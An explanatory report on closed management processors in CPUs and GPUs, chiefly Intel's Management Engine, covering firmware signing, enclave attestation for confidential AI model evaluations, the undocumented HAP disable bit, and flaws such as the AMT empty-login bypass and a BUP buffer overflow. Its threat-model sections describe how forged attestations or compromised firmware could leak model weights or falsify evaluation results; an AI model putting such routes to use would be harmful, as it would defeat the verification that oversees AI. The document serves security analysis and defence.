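# Closed management processors in CPUs and GPUs, and the suspicion that vendors control them

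## What management processors are and why enclaves depend on them

A management processor is a small processor that runs its own software and starts, manages or secures the main processor. It sits inside a computer chip or in the chipset beside it. Recent Intel and AMD CPUs (the central processors of PCs and servers) all come with one, and Nvidia's GPUs (the graphics processors that run most large AI models) contain several. The chip's vendor writes this software and keeps most of the source code private, so buyers cannot fully inspect it. They also cannot replace it, because the vendor designs the chip to reject any replacement the vendor has not approved.

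Some people therefore suspect that vendors, or the governments they answer to, could use these processors to get into other people's machines. This matters for AI because several research groups want to check claims about AI models inside enclaves, which are protected areas of a machine that even its operator should not be able to read. An enclave cannot be more trustworthy than the closed processors and firmware that set it up.

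### Why one chip holds so many processors

In PCs and servers with Intel or AMD chips, a helper processor prepares the machine before the main processor runs its first instruction. Heat and power also need constant regulation, whatever program is running. Encryption keys are safer where the main processor cannot read them. In Apple's devices, for instance, a separate security processor sends the keys to the encryption hardware over a dedicated channel, so the operating system never has access to them. A company's technicians may also want to reach a computer whose operating system has crashed, which requires a processor that runs independently of that system. Intel's Management Engine supports this kind of remote administration, among other jobs.

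The best public count of these helper cores comes from IBM's POWER9, a server chip with openly documented internals. The undated essay *Modern CPUs have a backstage cast* lists 22 of them beside the chip's 24 main cores. Twelve manage power for pairs of main cores, five regulate heat and power for the whole chip, one starts everything up, and four are unused on most systems. According to the essay, Intel and AMD chips are probably similar inside, but neither company documents them fully enough to confirm this.

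POWER9 also shows that closed start-up firmware is a choice, since the chip's owner can read and replace the code that starts it. According to the essay, Intel and AMD keep their secrets at the edge of the chip because they sell bare chips, while IBM traditionally sold whole servers and could keep its secrets in a higher layer of software.

According to Apple's *Peripheral processor security in Mac computers*, an attacker who infects the firmware of a peripheral processor, such as one for networking or graphics, can then attack software on the main CPU or capture the data that passes through the infected processor. The processors that start the machine, check its software and hold its keys have far more control over it.

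### From the power button to a running program

NIST, the US government's standards body, defines firmware as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in memory when the power is off. A computer runs several layers of firmware before anything appears on the screen.

When someone presses the power button, the management processor starts first, while the main processor stays off. It runs the boot ROM, a short program fixed in the silicon at the factory that not even the vendor can update. The boot ROM loads the next piece of firmware from a flash memory chip, checks that it is genuine and runs it. That firmware gets the main memory working and unpacks the main processor's first program into it. The management processor then starts the main processor, which loads the operating system, which in turn loads the user's programs.

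The open-source firmware project coreboot documents this order for AMD machines. *faulTPM* (2023) describes the same sequence and adds that once the main cores are running, the management processor loads a small operating system of its own and keeps running. Other makes divide the work differently. On iPhones and iPads, according to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the main processor itself runs the boot ROM as soon as the device is turned on.

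Firmware signing lets a chip check that firmware is genuine, using a pair of matched keys. The vendor keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature over a piece of firmware. The vendor can give the public key to anyone. Anyone who has it can confirm that the signature matches that exact firmware, but cannot use it to produce a new signature. *T-Edge* (2024) describes the usual arrangement. At the factory, the vendor stores in the chip a short fingerprint of the public key, called a hash. The firmware later arrives with the public key and the signature attached. The boot ROM hashes the attached key and, if the result matches the stored hash, uses the key to check the signature. Each boot stage then checks the next in a similar way.

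An owner cannot run different firmware unless one of these steps has a flaw. Writing new firmware to the flash chip may be easy, but the signature check fails without the vendor's private key. If the owner signs the firmware with their own key and attaches the matching public key, the hash comparison fails. The owner cannot change the stored hash either, because manufacturers "fuse" it into the hardware, and *SeCloak* (2020) explains that software cannot remove or modify a fused key. The boot ROM that compares the hashes is also fixed.

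This keeps out criminals as well as owners. *RTFM* (2024), which covers internet-connected devices, presents the scheme purely as protection: while the private key stays secret, only the manufacturer can update the firmware, "and therefore the firmware can be trusted". That conclusion holds only for someone who trusts the manufacturer, because a signature proves who approved the firmware, not what it does. The boot ROM will accept any version the vendor has signed, including one that copies out the owner's keys, and a government with enough power over the vendor could in principle demand such a version.

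### A secret model on a rival's premises

Suppose an AI developer in one country claims that its new model lacks some dangerous ability, and a rival in another country wants to test the claim. The developer will not hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, because anyone who has them can copy the model. The rival keeps its test questions secret because the developer could train the model to pass them. So the rival provides a machine in its own building. The developer sends the encrypted model into an enclave on that machine, the rival sends in the test, and only a score comes out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the same exchange between a regulator and a company, in which the regulator cannot access the model and the hardware's operator cannot access the tests.

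An enclave, also called a "trusted execution environment", works mainly by encryption. Each time an enclave starts, the chip generates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The rival owns the building and its engineers can put probes on the memory, but they will find only encrypted data.

The developer, though, is about to send its most valuable asset to a machine it has never seen, and needs to know what software that machine is running. The chip therefore produces an attestation, a signed report of what the enclave is running and on what firmware version. The machine hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the collected hashes with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable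 without Exposing the Model* (2026), the recipient checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the hashes match the expected software, and that the report contains a one-time number, which stops anyone from replaying an old report. In the example, both sides run these checks before they send anything.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google DeepMind model, on unpublished prompts from a safety benchmark. The test ran inside an enclave that combined an Intel CPU with an Nvidia GPU. A second test, with Singapore's AI safety institute, used private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context. The enclave ran in Google's own cloud, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and the outside evaluator accepted that some of the code running the model was closed to inspection.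 These parties were collaborators, and hostile states would probably dispute each of these arrangements.

Each check in an attestation relies on a layer underneath, down to the root of trust, the component that every later check assumes is trustworthy. The shorter definition in NIST's *roots of trust* entry is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, a reference document on attestation for the internet, defines roots of trust as the components that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence is generated about them. The manufacturer usually vouches for them.

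Management processors sit at or near this bottom layer. In *All Your Secrets Belong to Us*, the security researcher Dohrmann explains that the management processor on AMD's server chips creates and attests the enclaves, and that its firmware can write to any memory. *Behind the Last Line of Defense* (2020) argues more generally that low-level management components, which ought to be a system's last defence, are instead a single point of failure.

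Trask and colleagues concede that users cannot rebuild this layer from source and must trust the vendor. They call that unavoidable, since the attestation already depends on the same vendor's keys, but they offer two reassurances. The firmware's security version affects the key that signs the report, so a verifier can reject outdated versions. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator cannot single out a victim. The second reassurance answers worries about the operator better than worries about the vendor, which could sign a special build for one buyer. If that build carried the usual version number, a report of version numbers would not reveal it.

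The harm a compromised management processor can do depends on who controls it. If the rival controls it, the rival gets a copy of the developer's weights, which no later patch can recall. If the developer controls it, the developer gets the rival's test questions, and the rival can learn very little from future high scores. Either party could also falsify the result. The developer could have the firmware attest to the agreed model while a safer one answered the questions, and the rival could have it change a pass to a fail. A vendor's home government, if friendly to neither party, might take both the weights and the questions.

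Trask and colleagues say the protection fails only if the machine's operator and the chip maker collude. That is a strong assurance for a company renting space in a commercial cloud. Between rival states, its strength depends on which country the chip maker belongs to. If it belongs to the rival's country, the chip maker and the operator answer to the same government, and a single order may be enough to make them collude. If it belongs to the developer's country, the developer can worry less about its weights, but the rival has to trust a company under its opponent's law to protect its tests and the accuracy of the score.

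Using several vendors helps with only part of this. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which describes a prototype built on Amazon's enclaves, suggests running the same audit on different makes of hardware so that each party can pick the attestation it trusts. The paper also notes that this makes a false result harder to pass off but increases the risk of a leak, because the model and the test now sit in several enclaves and breaking any one of them is enough to expose both.

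### Capability, vulnerability and intent

Everything above describes what a management processor could do. Claims that it does these things, or was ever meant to, need other evidence, so the three claims should be kept separate.

Capability means that the processor has enough access to read memory, stop the machine or sign a false report. This follows from the design, and vendors often document it. Vulnerability means that a mistake lets an outsider use that access, which researchers can prove by demonstrating an attack. Intent means that someone deliberately added a hidden means of access. Proof of intent would have to come from evidence such as internal documents, testimony, or code with no innocent explanation.

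The word "backdoor" implies intent. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors in software, defines one as a hidden mechanism, built by developers, that gives undue privileges to those who know about it. Zdziarski's *Backdoor* (2016) proposes counting a mechanism as a backdoor only if it meets three criteria: intent, consent and access. A remote-administration feature that a company knowingly switches on for its own laptops would presumably not qualify, however much power it gives, because the company consented to it.

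A control channel is any route, open or hidden, by which a vendor or government could command, watch or stop a chip after it is sold. A published feature that disables stolen machines is one example.

In practice, a deliberate backdoor is hard to tell from an accidental vulnerability, because anyone planting a backdoor has good reason to make it look like a mistake. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) uses the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor that its maker could plausibly pass off as a genuine bug. A serious flaw in a management processor is therefore weak evidence of intent, since ordinary programming often produces such flaws. A prompt apology and patch from the vendor also do little to show that the flaw was accidental.

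### Forms a hidden channel could take

The most familiar form of suspected vendor control is a remote command that the management processor receives over the network and acts on. Defenders can at least watch for the traffic or unplug the network cable.

Disconnecting a machine from the internet does not stop a backdoor whose trigger needs no network. *Reverse Engineering of RFID devices* (2015) notes that backdoors added by manufacturers often wait for a secret combination of inputs that opens a high-privilege mode, and that testing a product through its normal inputs and outputs cannot catch everything. If the trigger is one particular 128-bit number, there are about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> candidates, so no tester will find it by chance. In the example, the rival can disconnect its machine, but it still has to load the developer's encrypted files, which could contain a trigger.

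A leak of secrets can be even harder to notice, because the chip doesn't have to send out anything unusual. In *TPM-FAIL*, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019) recovered a private signing key from a security module in Intel's firmware just by measuring how long signatures took. They needed about 1,300 measurements and less than two minutes. Intel attributed the leak to an outdated code library, but a deliberate leak could look the same.

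A false attestation may not involve the victim's enclave. Anyone who holds the manufacturer's certification keys, or has extracted the private key of one genuine chip, could sign a valid-looking report for a machine that has no enclave running. The report would pass the developer's check, and the developer would send its weights into ordinary memory, where the rival could read them. Taking the chip apart afterwards might reveal nothing, because the fault would lie with whoever had the keys.

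## Intel's Management Engine and the disable bit made for a US government programme

Intel has built a management processor, the Management Engine (ME), into most of its chipsets since 2008. In August 2017 researchers at Positive Technologies, a Moscow security company, published an undocumented setting that halts the ME early in start-up. Intel confirmed that the setting came from work on a US government security programme, which added to suspicion that the government knew of a danger in the ME and quietly protected only its own machines. How far that suspicion is justified depends on what the ME does and what the setting switches off.

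### A processor that kept gaining jobs

The ME began as the hardware for Active Management Technology (AMT), Intel's remote-administration feature for business computers. According to Skochinsky and Corna's *Intel ME*, the first version appeared in 2005 inside a network controller. A year later Intel moved it into the chipset, which links the main processor to the rest of the machine. Intel later added fan control, clock settings, an anti-theft service and a security module for storing keys. Many of these functions benefit from a processor that the operating system cannot interfere with, and Skochinsky and Corna find it logical that Intel reused the one it already had. They judge it "pretty unlikely" that the ME is only a backdoor made for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, as is popularly claimed.

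Intel redesigned the ME for version 11, released in 2015. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, by Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies, who worked with their colleague Dmitry Sklyarov, is the fullest early account of that version. Earlier versions ran on a core with an instruction set that few analysts knew, but version 11 runs on a 32-bit x86 core, which uses the same family of instructions as ordinary PC processors. The core's design derives from Intel's 486 chip of 1989, with some instructions from the later Pentium. The chipset contains three such cores, and only the ME's is switched on in every chipset model.

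This core runs a modified version of MINIX, a small operating system, with its own processes, drivers, memory manager and file system. A cryptographic processor beside it handles encryption, hashing and signatures. The change of design also let analysts use mature tools for reverse-engineering x86 programs, which Intel may not have wanted.

### Intel's description and the researchers' findings

Intel later confirmed the main points about the hardware. Its white paper *Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022), which uses the ME's current name, describes a processor based on the 486 and an operating system based on MINIX. It adds that the ME has between 512 and 1,920 kilobytes of internal memory that the main processor cannot read, and that its cryptographic hardware has special key slots, which let the ME's firmware use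 a key without being able to read its value. *Intel Management Engine Deep Dive*, by the outside researcher Bosch, also describes a core derived from the 486, with 1.5 megabytes of internal memory.

Accounts differ on what the ME can reach. Gehler and colleagues write that it can access "a limited number of interfaces", such as wired and wireless networking. Positive Technologies argued that it has access to almost all data on the computer, because almost all traffic between the main processor and external devices passes through the chipset, where the ME is located. In a later article, *Last barrier destroyed*, the company says the ME has unrestricted access to memory, though it also praises the ME's security architecture as the work of "top-notch professionals".

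Skochinsky and Corna are more cautious. They say the ME can read and write main memory without involving the main processor, but that the hardware blocks some sensitive regions. As far as they know, it needs help from the computer's own firmware or drivers to use most other devices. None of these authors doubts that malicious code on the ME could do great damage, but they disagree about whether it could reach everything on the computer. Intel's paper does not list the blocked regions in a way that would settle this.

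The ME's use of the network depends on the model. The web server and remote-desktop server that alarm people belong to AMT, which Intel leaves out of its consumer models and servers. Ermolov and Goryachy's *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* lists the network as a way into the ME only on vPro machines, Intel's business line. On those machines, an administrator can reach AMT while the computer is off, as long as it has power and a network connection. But the ME does not always keep running, according to Skochinsky and Corna. In some power states it shuts down with the rest of the machine, and in others it stops after a timeout.

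### Changes since version 11

Gehler and colleagues cover versions 14 to 16, which Intel shipped with its Comet Lake, Tiger Lake and Alder Lake generations. The core and the operating system are of the same kind as in version 11. Most of the changes concern attackers from outside:

- From version 12, the module that brings up the hardware has fewer privileges. It can no longer create new processes or use the ME's most important keys.
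- The same version introduced a defence against rollback, the loading of old firmware with known flaws. The chip permanently records the lowest firmware version it will accept, if the computer's manufacturer turns this on.
- From version 15, the boot ROM can issue the certificates with which parts of the ME prove that they are genuine. Up to version 14, a machine needed a new key from Intel's servers after a serious security failure.
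- Version 16 has detectors for attacks that disturb the chip with voltage glitches or electromagnetic pulses.

Intel has also added more closed processors. Its Core Ultra chips include a Partner Security Engine, which Intel says Microsoft's Pluton security system will use. Intel has kept the ME as well. Intel (2025) published a security policy for the ME's cryptographic module in the Alder Lake chipset, as part of a US government validation scheme. Gehler and colleagues also mention external audits and independent code reviews but do not give the results.

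### Why the owner cannot just erase it

Dasharo, a project that makes open-source start-up firmware, states that the Management Engine (ME) could be removed completely until Intel's Nehalem generation, which came with ME version 6. On the next machines, a computer without valid ME firmware started normally but switched itself off after 30 minutes. According to the documentation for me_cleaner, a tool for shrinking the ME's firmware, Intel probably did this to enforce its anti-theft feature, since a thief could otherwise have erased the ME. Later machines do not start at all without valid ME firmware, and in version 11 the main processor itself depends on that firmware to start.

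In September 2016 Trammell Hudson, a firmware researcher, erased the first four kilobytes of the ME's firmware on a laptop, which was still running hours later. Nicola Corna, then an engineering student in Milan, worked out which parts of the firmware the computer needed and wrote me_cleaner to delete the rest.

The tool works without Intel's private key because Intel signs each partition of the firmware image separately, and the table that lists the partitions carries only a checksum, which anyone can recalculate. Deleting a partition therefore leaves the remaining signatures valid. Each partition contains modules, whose hashes are stored in the partition's signed header, and the ME checks a module against its hash when it loads it. A changed module would fail that check, but a missing one causes an error only when the ME tries to load it, and by then the computer has started.

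On versions 6 to 10, according to Skochinsky and Corna, only two modules had to stay, and an image of up to 5 megabytes shrank to 84 kilobytes. One of the two, BUP (short for BringUp), contains the code that turns off the 30-minute timer, so the trimmed machines keep running. On version 11 and later, four modules had to stay, and an image of up to 6.6 megabytes shrank to 330 kilobytes. Positive Technologies had given the trimmed sizes as 90 and 650 kilobytes a few months earlier. It also warned that a trimmed machine might still shut down after about half an hour, because some errors put the ME into a recovery mode with a time limit. The laptop maker Purism addressed this risk by testing its machines for more than 31 minutes, according to its *Intel's Management Engine*.

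An owner who deletes ME code loses AMT, the built-in security module, overclocking and the protected playback of some video. Skochinsky and Corna list parts of SGX, one of Intel's enclave technologies, among the losses, so an owner who removes ME code out of distrust may lose functions that an enclave needs.

### A public demand for an off switch

In May 2017, after Intel disclosed a serious flaw in AMT, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, called the ME a largely undocumented master controller. Its main concern was security flaws. The EFF argued that every large program has some, and that the operating system can neither see attacks on the ME nor log them reliably. Owners could switch off AMT but not the other modules, which might have flaws as bad or worse. The EFF wanted Intel to document the modules, let customers audit the code and offer a supported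 way to disable the ME. If the ME could not be disabled, the group wanted Intel to allow minimal firmware that outsiders could check.

Skochinsky and Corna dispute one part of this, the EFF's claim that an audit is impossible because the source code is secret. They point out that researchers found the publicly known flaws without it, by reading documents, watching network traffic and analysing the firmware. They prefer to study the finished program because it is what the chip actually runs, though they concede that this takes a lot of time.

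Intel asked the EFF for two corrections. The ME sits in the chipset, not on the same piece of silicon as the main processor, and what the EFF had called a second flaw was a further consequence of the first. The EFF made both changes and kept its conclusions. The EFF had also written that "there is presently no way to disable or limit the Management Engine in general". Intel did not correct that sentence, although the chips already contained a setting that did much of what the EFF was asking for.

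### How the researchers found the bit

The ME's firmware is stored in the same flash chip as the computer's other start-up firmware, and anyone can copy it with an inexpensive device. Reading the copy was harder because Intel compresses many modules with a Huffman code, which replaces common pieces of data with short patterns of bits. Decompressing them requires a table that matches patterns to data, which Intel built into the chipset and left out of the firmware file. Ermolov, Goryachy and Sklyarov recovered the tables for version 11 and published a program that unpacks the firmware so that others could examine it.

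Their second source was Intel's software. Intel gives computer manufacturers tools for configuring the ME and writing it to flash. These tools are not public, but copies circulate on the internet. The researchers extracted many configuration files from them that name and describe individual settings. One field was named "reserve_hap", and the comment beside it read "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable". They searched the web and found that this was a programme linked to the NSA.

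When they set the bit, the computer started normally. Intel's status tool reported that the ME was in "Alt Disable Mode", and the ME no longer responded to commands from the operating system. This was weak evidence that the ME was disabled, since the status message came from the ME itself. Because they had unpacked the firmware, they could trace what the bit did.

### Where the ME halts

When the machine gets power, the ME's boot ROM runs first. It checks Intel's signature and loads RBE, a small extension of the boot ROM stored in flash. RBE checks and loads three further modules: KERNEL, the core of the operating system; SYSLIB, a library of shared functions; and BUP. The kernel then creates BUP as its first process, and BUP takes the computer through five stages:

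1. BUP finds out why the machine is starting, for example because someone pressed the power button or woke it from sleep. It reads its configuration and determines the mode. HAP is one of several modes that leave most of the ME switched off.
2. It sets up the clocks that time the rest of the hardware. It also initialises Boot Guard, the feature that checks whether the computer's start-up firmware is genuine.
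3. It waits for the power controller to confirm that the main processor has started, and from then on it watches for requests to restart or shut down.
4. It initialises internal hardware and waits for the computer's own start-up firmware to report that main memory works and that the ME has a reserved area in it.
5. In normal mode it starts the ME's remaining processes. In HAP mode it enters a loop instead, and leaves it only when the power controller reports an event such as a restart or shutdown.

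The bit takes effect at the fifth stage. By then the boot ROM, RBE, KERNEL, SYSLIB and BUP have run, and the main processor is working. Everything that normally follows, including AMT and its network software, never starts.

Positive Technologies tested this reading by deleting modules that the ME needs in normal operation and then setting the bit. The ME did not crash, as it should have if it had continued past the fifth stage without them. The researchers also looked for code in RBE, KERNEL and SYSLIB that could bring the ME out of HAP mode and found none. They could not read the boot ROM at the time, so they studied what seemed to be a copy in pre-release firmware. Later in 2017, Ermolov and Goryachy reported that they had extracted the actual boot ROM.

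Corna had independently identified the same four essential modules some weeks before the Positive Technologies article appeared. Skochinsky then found a comparable switch, the AltMeDisable bit, in ME versions before 11. On one older laptop, the ME reported a damaged image when code was deleted without setting the bit, but reported no error and a disabled state when the bit was also set.

When the HAP bit is on, BUP sets an additional bit in Boot Guard's policies. Positive Technologies could not find out what that bit controls, and Corna (2018) still called the outcome unknown in *HAP AltMeDisable bit*. Owners who set the HAP bit to protect against flaws in the ME therefore can't tell whether they are also tightening Boot Guard's checks or relaxing them, which would make it easier to tamper with the firmware that starts the main processor.

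### Whether a halted ME is off

Sellers and critics soon argued over the word "disabled". In *Hardware vendors offering systems with Intel ME disabled*, posted to the coreboot project's mailing list, Pearson (2017) objected that an ME with the bit set is limited but still active, and remains "a serious security threat". Youness Alaoui, a developer at Purism, replied that the ME's core stops during start-up, ignores all messages and never boots its kernel. Pearson asked what proof he had that the kernel halts.

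On that point the published analysis of version 11 favours Pearson, since the kernel must run to create BUP, and BUP keeps waiting in a loop for messages about power. Alaoui was right that an attacker has very little left to communicate with. On a later Purism laptop with ME version 14, according to coreboot's *Purism Librem 14*, the bit also switches off the interfaces the main processor normally uses to communicate with the ME.

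Setting the HAP bit stops outsiders from exploiting flaws in AMT and other late modules, because those modules never run. Flaws in the five early components can still be exploited. Ermolov and Goryachy had already reported one, in BUP, to Intel in June 2017, two months before the article on the HAP bit appeared.

The bit gives much less protection against Intel itself. It works only because BUP, which Intel writes and signs, reads the setting and enters the loop. Intel could sign a version of BUP that reports "Alt Disable Mode" and keeps working, or one that does harm in the first four stages. Ermolov and Goryachy note that BUP in version 11 has access to the hardware that copies data in and out of memory. A buyer who is worried about Intel, or about US government orders to Intel, still has to trust the code that runs before the halt.

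### Who sells machines with the ME disabled

Small companies with privacy-minded customers acted first. Purism announced in 2017 that its laptops would ship with the ME disabled, and said the next step was to remove it entirely. On its early models, it both set the disable bit and deleted the surplus code. System76, another seller of Linux computers, promised firmware updates that would disable the ME on its recent machines.

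PC Perspective (2017) reported in December that Dell's website offered two laptops and a tablet with the ME "inoperable" for about $20 extra. Dell replied that the option had appeared by mistake. It said it had for years disabled the ME in the factory for some commercial customers who asked, but had not offered this to the general public because it could also disable other functions.

Dell did not explain its method, but Pearson thought it highly likely that the company set the HAP bit. Dasharo instead cites Dell as an example of a company that offers "soft-disabling", in which the start-up firmware disables the ME by sending it a message. Another message can reverse this, and the complete ME firmware stays in the machine. Computers sold as "ME disabled" may therefore have had the ME disabled in quite different ways.

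Later sellers of computers with the ME disabled include Star Labs and the Dutch firm NovaCustom. Star Labs' *The Intel Management Engine* tells customers how to check that the ME is off, and Hackaday's *Disabling Intel's Backdoors On Modern Laptops* (2023) features a NovaCustom laptop. Deleting the ME's code has become harder. According to *ME_Cleaner and new CPUs*, a discussion on Purism's user forum, no tool could trim ME firmware after version 11, and the position of the HAP bit varies between models. The bit is still in use, and Libreboot (2025), a project that replaces start-up firmware, set it when adding support for another computer.

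Most of this experience comes from laptops and small computers, whereas large AI models run on servers, where the ME has different firmware. Positive Technologies found, for instance, that one accidental way of disabling version 11, which depends on deleting its settings file, does not work on servers. In a test between rival states, the remote party also could not inspect the flash chip to see whether the bit was set, so it would have to rely on a report from the machine.

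### A sanctioned company as a source

In April 2021 the US Treasury sanctioned Positive Technologies, accusing it of supporting Russian intelligence services. The company denied this. Someone inclined to dismiss the HAP findings might cite the sanctions, since a firm close to Russian intelligence could have reasons to embarrass an American chipmaker.

The central findings, however, do not depend on the company's honesty. Intel confirmed the bit and its connection with the US programme. Corna independently found the same essential modules. Purism and Libreboot have set the bit on their own machines, and anyone with the published unpacking tool can check what BUP does at the fifth stage. The company's claim that no code leads out of HAP mode deserves a little more caution, because it is based on searching for such code and finding none, and fewer people are likely to have repeated the whole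 search.

The sanctions bear more on what the company might have left out than on what it published. If it did have close ties to an intelligence service, it could have published some discoveries and passed others on in private. That would be a reason to suspect the ME has more flaws than the public knows of, but the published ones would still be real.

### Why a government programme wanted the switch

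Intel gave the same short explanation to Positive Technologies and to The Register for its article *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch*. Intel said it sometimes explores changing or disabling features for customers with special requirements. Computer manufacturers had asked for this change because a customer of theirs was evaluating the High Assurance Platform programme. Intel said the changes "underwent a limited validation cycle and are not an officially supported configuration".

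The NSA discussed the programme openly. Its presentation *High Assurance Platform (HAP) High Assurance Challenges* (Dobry, 2009) describes a single workstation from which an official could use several networks of different secrecy levels without data leaking between them. The NSA wanted to build it from commercial hardware and software wherever possible, and Dell was already selling a first version. In *Using Trusted Computing Technologies to Provide Security in a Connected World*, the agency offered free source code and documentation to qualified organisations. It later urged companies to adopt such technologies too.

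Neither the presentation nor the NSA's data sheet mentions the ME, so the reason for the request has to be inferred. The simplest inference is that the ME did not fit the design. According to the data sheet, the release planned for autumn 2010 would include hardware limits on which parts of memory each device could reach. A second computer in the chipset, with its own access to memory and sometimes to the network, is an obvious problem in a machine meant to keep secret and unclassified data apart. Positive Technologies similarly wrote that government agencies typically want to reduce the chance of leaks and that the bit probably served that purpose. An agency that had decided to buy ordinary PCs would have to ask for fewer features in them, whether or not it suspected anyone of planting something.

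There is also good evidence for the less flattering reading. Intel built a way to shut down most of the ME, left it out of its public documentation and did not mention it when the EFF publicly asked for one. Gehler and colleagues do not mention it either in their 41-page paper on the ME's security from 2022. Intel would presumably say that it had not tested the setting enough to support it, and Dell's remark about lost functions makes that plausible. Whoever answered the EFF may also not have known about the bit. Still, the government's request, though cautious, apparently had an unfair result, because a government customer and some corporate buyers could get a protection that ordinary buyers did not know existed.

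The stronger claim is that the NSA wanted the bit because it knew of a backdoor. Skochinsky and Corna ask why a government that controlled Intel would need to request a bit. But a government with a hidden way into everyone's computers would still want it closed on its own machines, in case an enemy discovered it. Leaked documents from 2013 show that the NSA did have a programme for inserting vulnerabilities into commercial products, though any link between that programme and the ME is conjecture. An NSA official openly said at about the time of HAP that the agency wanted to influence how companies developed their technology, according to IT World Canada's *NSA product accreditations lag security advances*.

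But an agency that knew of no backdoor would also have wanted the switch, because the ME was a large, closed program with access to memory. The bit is to be expected either way, so finding it should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the agency knew of a backdoor. If anything, Intel's labelling points away from a conspiracy, because the programme's full name appeared in plain English in configuration tools that Intel gave to computer manufacturers, many of them in Asia. A Chinese industry association nevertheless cited the bit in its later case against Intel.

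Intel has said that it "does not and will not design backdoors for access into its products". The HAP bit is consistent with that statement because it gives nobody access to anything, but it shows that Intel was willing to put an undocumented function into a mass-market chip at one customer's request. Buyers around the world had owned machines with version 11 for about two years before three outsiders disclosed the bit.

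## Flaws that gave outsiders control of the Management Engine

In 2017, researchers showed that people with no connection to Intel could take over parts of the ME. One flaw let strangers log in to AMT over a network. Another let an attacker run their own code on the ME itself. In 2020, Positive Technologies described a flaw in the ME's boot ROM. Each flaw has a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly known vulnerability, and a severity score out of 10.

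### A login that accepted an empty answer

Intel disclosed the AMT login flaw, CVE-2017-5689, on 1 May 2017. Maksim Malyutin of the security company Embedi had found it. Evdokimov, Ermolov and Malyutin, in *INTEL AMT. STEALTH BREAKTHROUGH*, later explained the cause. (This is Alexander Ermolov of Embedi, not Mark Ermolov of Positive Technologies.)

When an administrator logs in to AMT, the browser combines the password with a random value from AMT and sends a hash of the result instead of the password itself. AMT then compares this hash with the one it expects. The flaw was that AMT compared only as many characters as it had received, so it accepted a login with an empty response.

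An intruder could then do whatever AMT allows an administrator to do, such as restart the machine or, on many models, view its screen and use its keyboard. The attack worked regardless of the operating system, even on computers that were switched off but still had power. Evdokimov and colleagues found that some vulnerable machines were reachable from the open internet.

Intel (2017) rated the severity of the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for attacks over a network, which required only that the owner had set AMT up. It rated a second route 8.4, in which any user of a machine, even one without administrator rights, could set up AMT and use it to gain more control. The flaw was in firmware versions 6 to 11.6 of AMT and two related products. According to CERT-EU's *UPDATE Critical Privileges Escalation Vulnerability in Intel AMT Service*, those versions cover essentially every Intel platform with these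 products from 2008 to 2017. The flaw did not affect consumer PCs with consumer firmware or servers with Intel's separate server version of the ME firmware.

Intel fixed the flaw with new firmware, but owners had to get it from their computer's manufacturer. Intel's advisory links to separate update pages for HP, Lenovo, Dell, Fujitsu and several others. If a manufacturer had no update, Intel offered owners only a guide to reducing the risk. Siemens issued its own advisory for industrial PCs.

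Attackers did not need much skill to exploit the flaw. The security company Tenable rediscovered it after the first news reports, and once the details were public, someone added it to Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit. CIRCL's *CVE-2017-5689* (2017), a database entry that Luxembourg's computer-incident centre keeps up to date, records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of actively exploited vulnerabilities in January 2022. The entry names no attackers or victims and lists ransomware use as unknown. In September 2026, more than nine years after the fix, the entry's automated estimate of the chance that attackers would use the flaw in the near future was 92%.

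Embedi also found that some cheaper desktop boards contained much the same ME firmware as the business models. On two boards that did not officially support AMT, the researchers switched AMT on with a program running on the main processor. Such boards had no menu for switching it off again. Someone who had deliberately bought a computer without AMT might therefore have had a dormant copy of it.

### A spy group that needed no flaw

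In June 2017 Microsoft reported that a hacking group it calls PLATINUM had used AMT to hide its communications. PLATINUM had been active since at least 2009, according to SecurityWeek, and had attacked government bodies, intelligence agencies, defence institutes and internet providers in South and Southeast Asia.

PLATINUM had adapted its file-transfer tool to send data through Serial-over-LAN, an AMT feature that gives administrators a text connection to a remote machine even when its operating system has crashed. The ME sends and receives this traffic through its own network software, so the traffic bypasses any firewall running on the computer, and the connection works even if the user has turned off networking in the operating system.

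Microsoft studied the tool with Intel and concluded that it did not exploit a vulnerability in AMT. The feature is off by default and needs a username and password. PLATINUM had either stolen the credentials for machines where AMT was already on, or first taken over the machines and then set up AMT with its own password. Either way, it already had administrator rights. Microsoft had seen the tool on only a handful of computers, all in Southeast Asia, and knew of no earlier malware that misused chipset features in this way.

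In this case, attackers misused AMT without exploiting a vulnerability in it. AMT worked as Intel had documented, but it gave them a channel that the victim's own security software could not block. The channel was harder to notice but not invisible. Equipment elsewhere on the network could in principle have seen the traffic, and Microsoft said its own security product for Windows could tell this misuse from normal administration.

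### Unsigned code on the ME

AMT is one of several applications on the ME, so the login flaw gave an attacker AMT's powers but not control of the ME itself. Ermolov and Goryachy found a flaw that did give that control and reported it to Intel on 27 June 2017. Intel acknowledged the flaw three weeks later, paid them a bounty and published its advisory, INTEL-SA-00086, on 20 November. By Ermolov and Goryachy's count, researchers had publicly shown only one earlier flaw that let outsiders run their own code on the ME, in 2009.

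The mistake was a buffer overflow, in which a program copies data into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits. The surplus overwrites whatever is next in memory, which may include information that determines what the processor does next. BUP, the ME's start-up module, copied data from a configuration file for a debugging component in this way. Intel signs BUP but did not sign the file, so a forged file could cause an overflow in the genuine BUP without failing the signature check. The ME had two standard defences against overflows, but weaknesses in its design let the researchers get around both.

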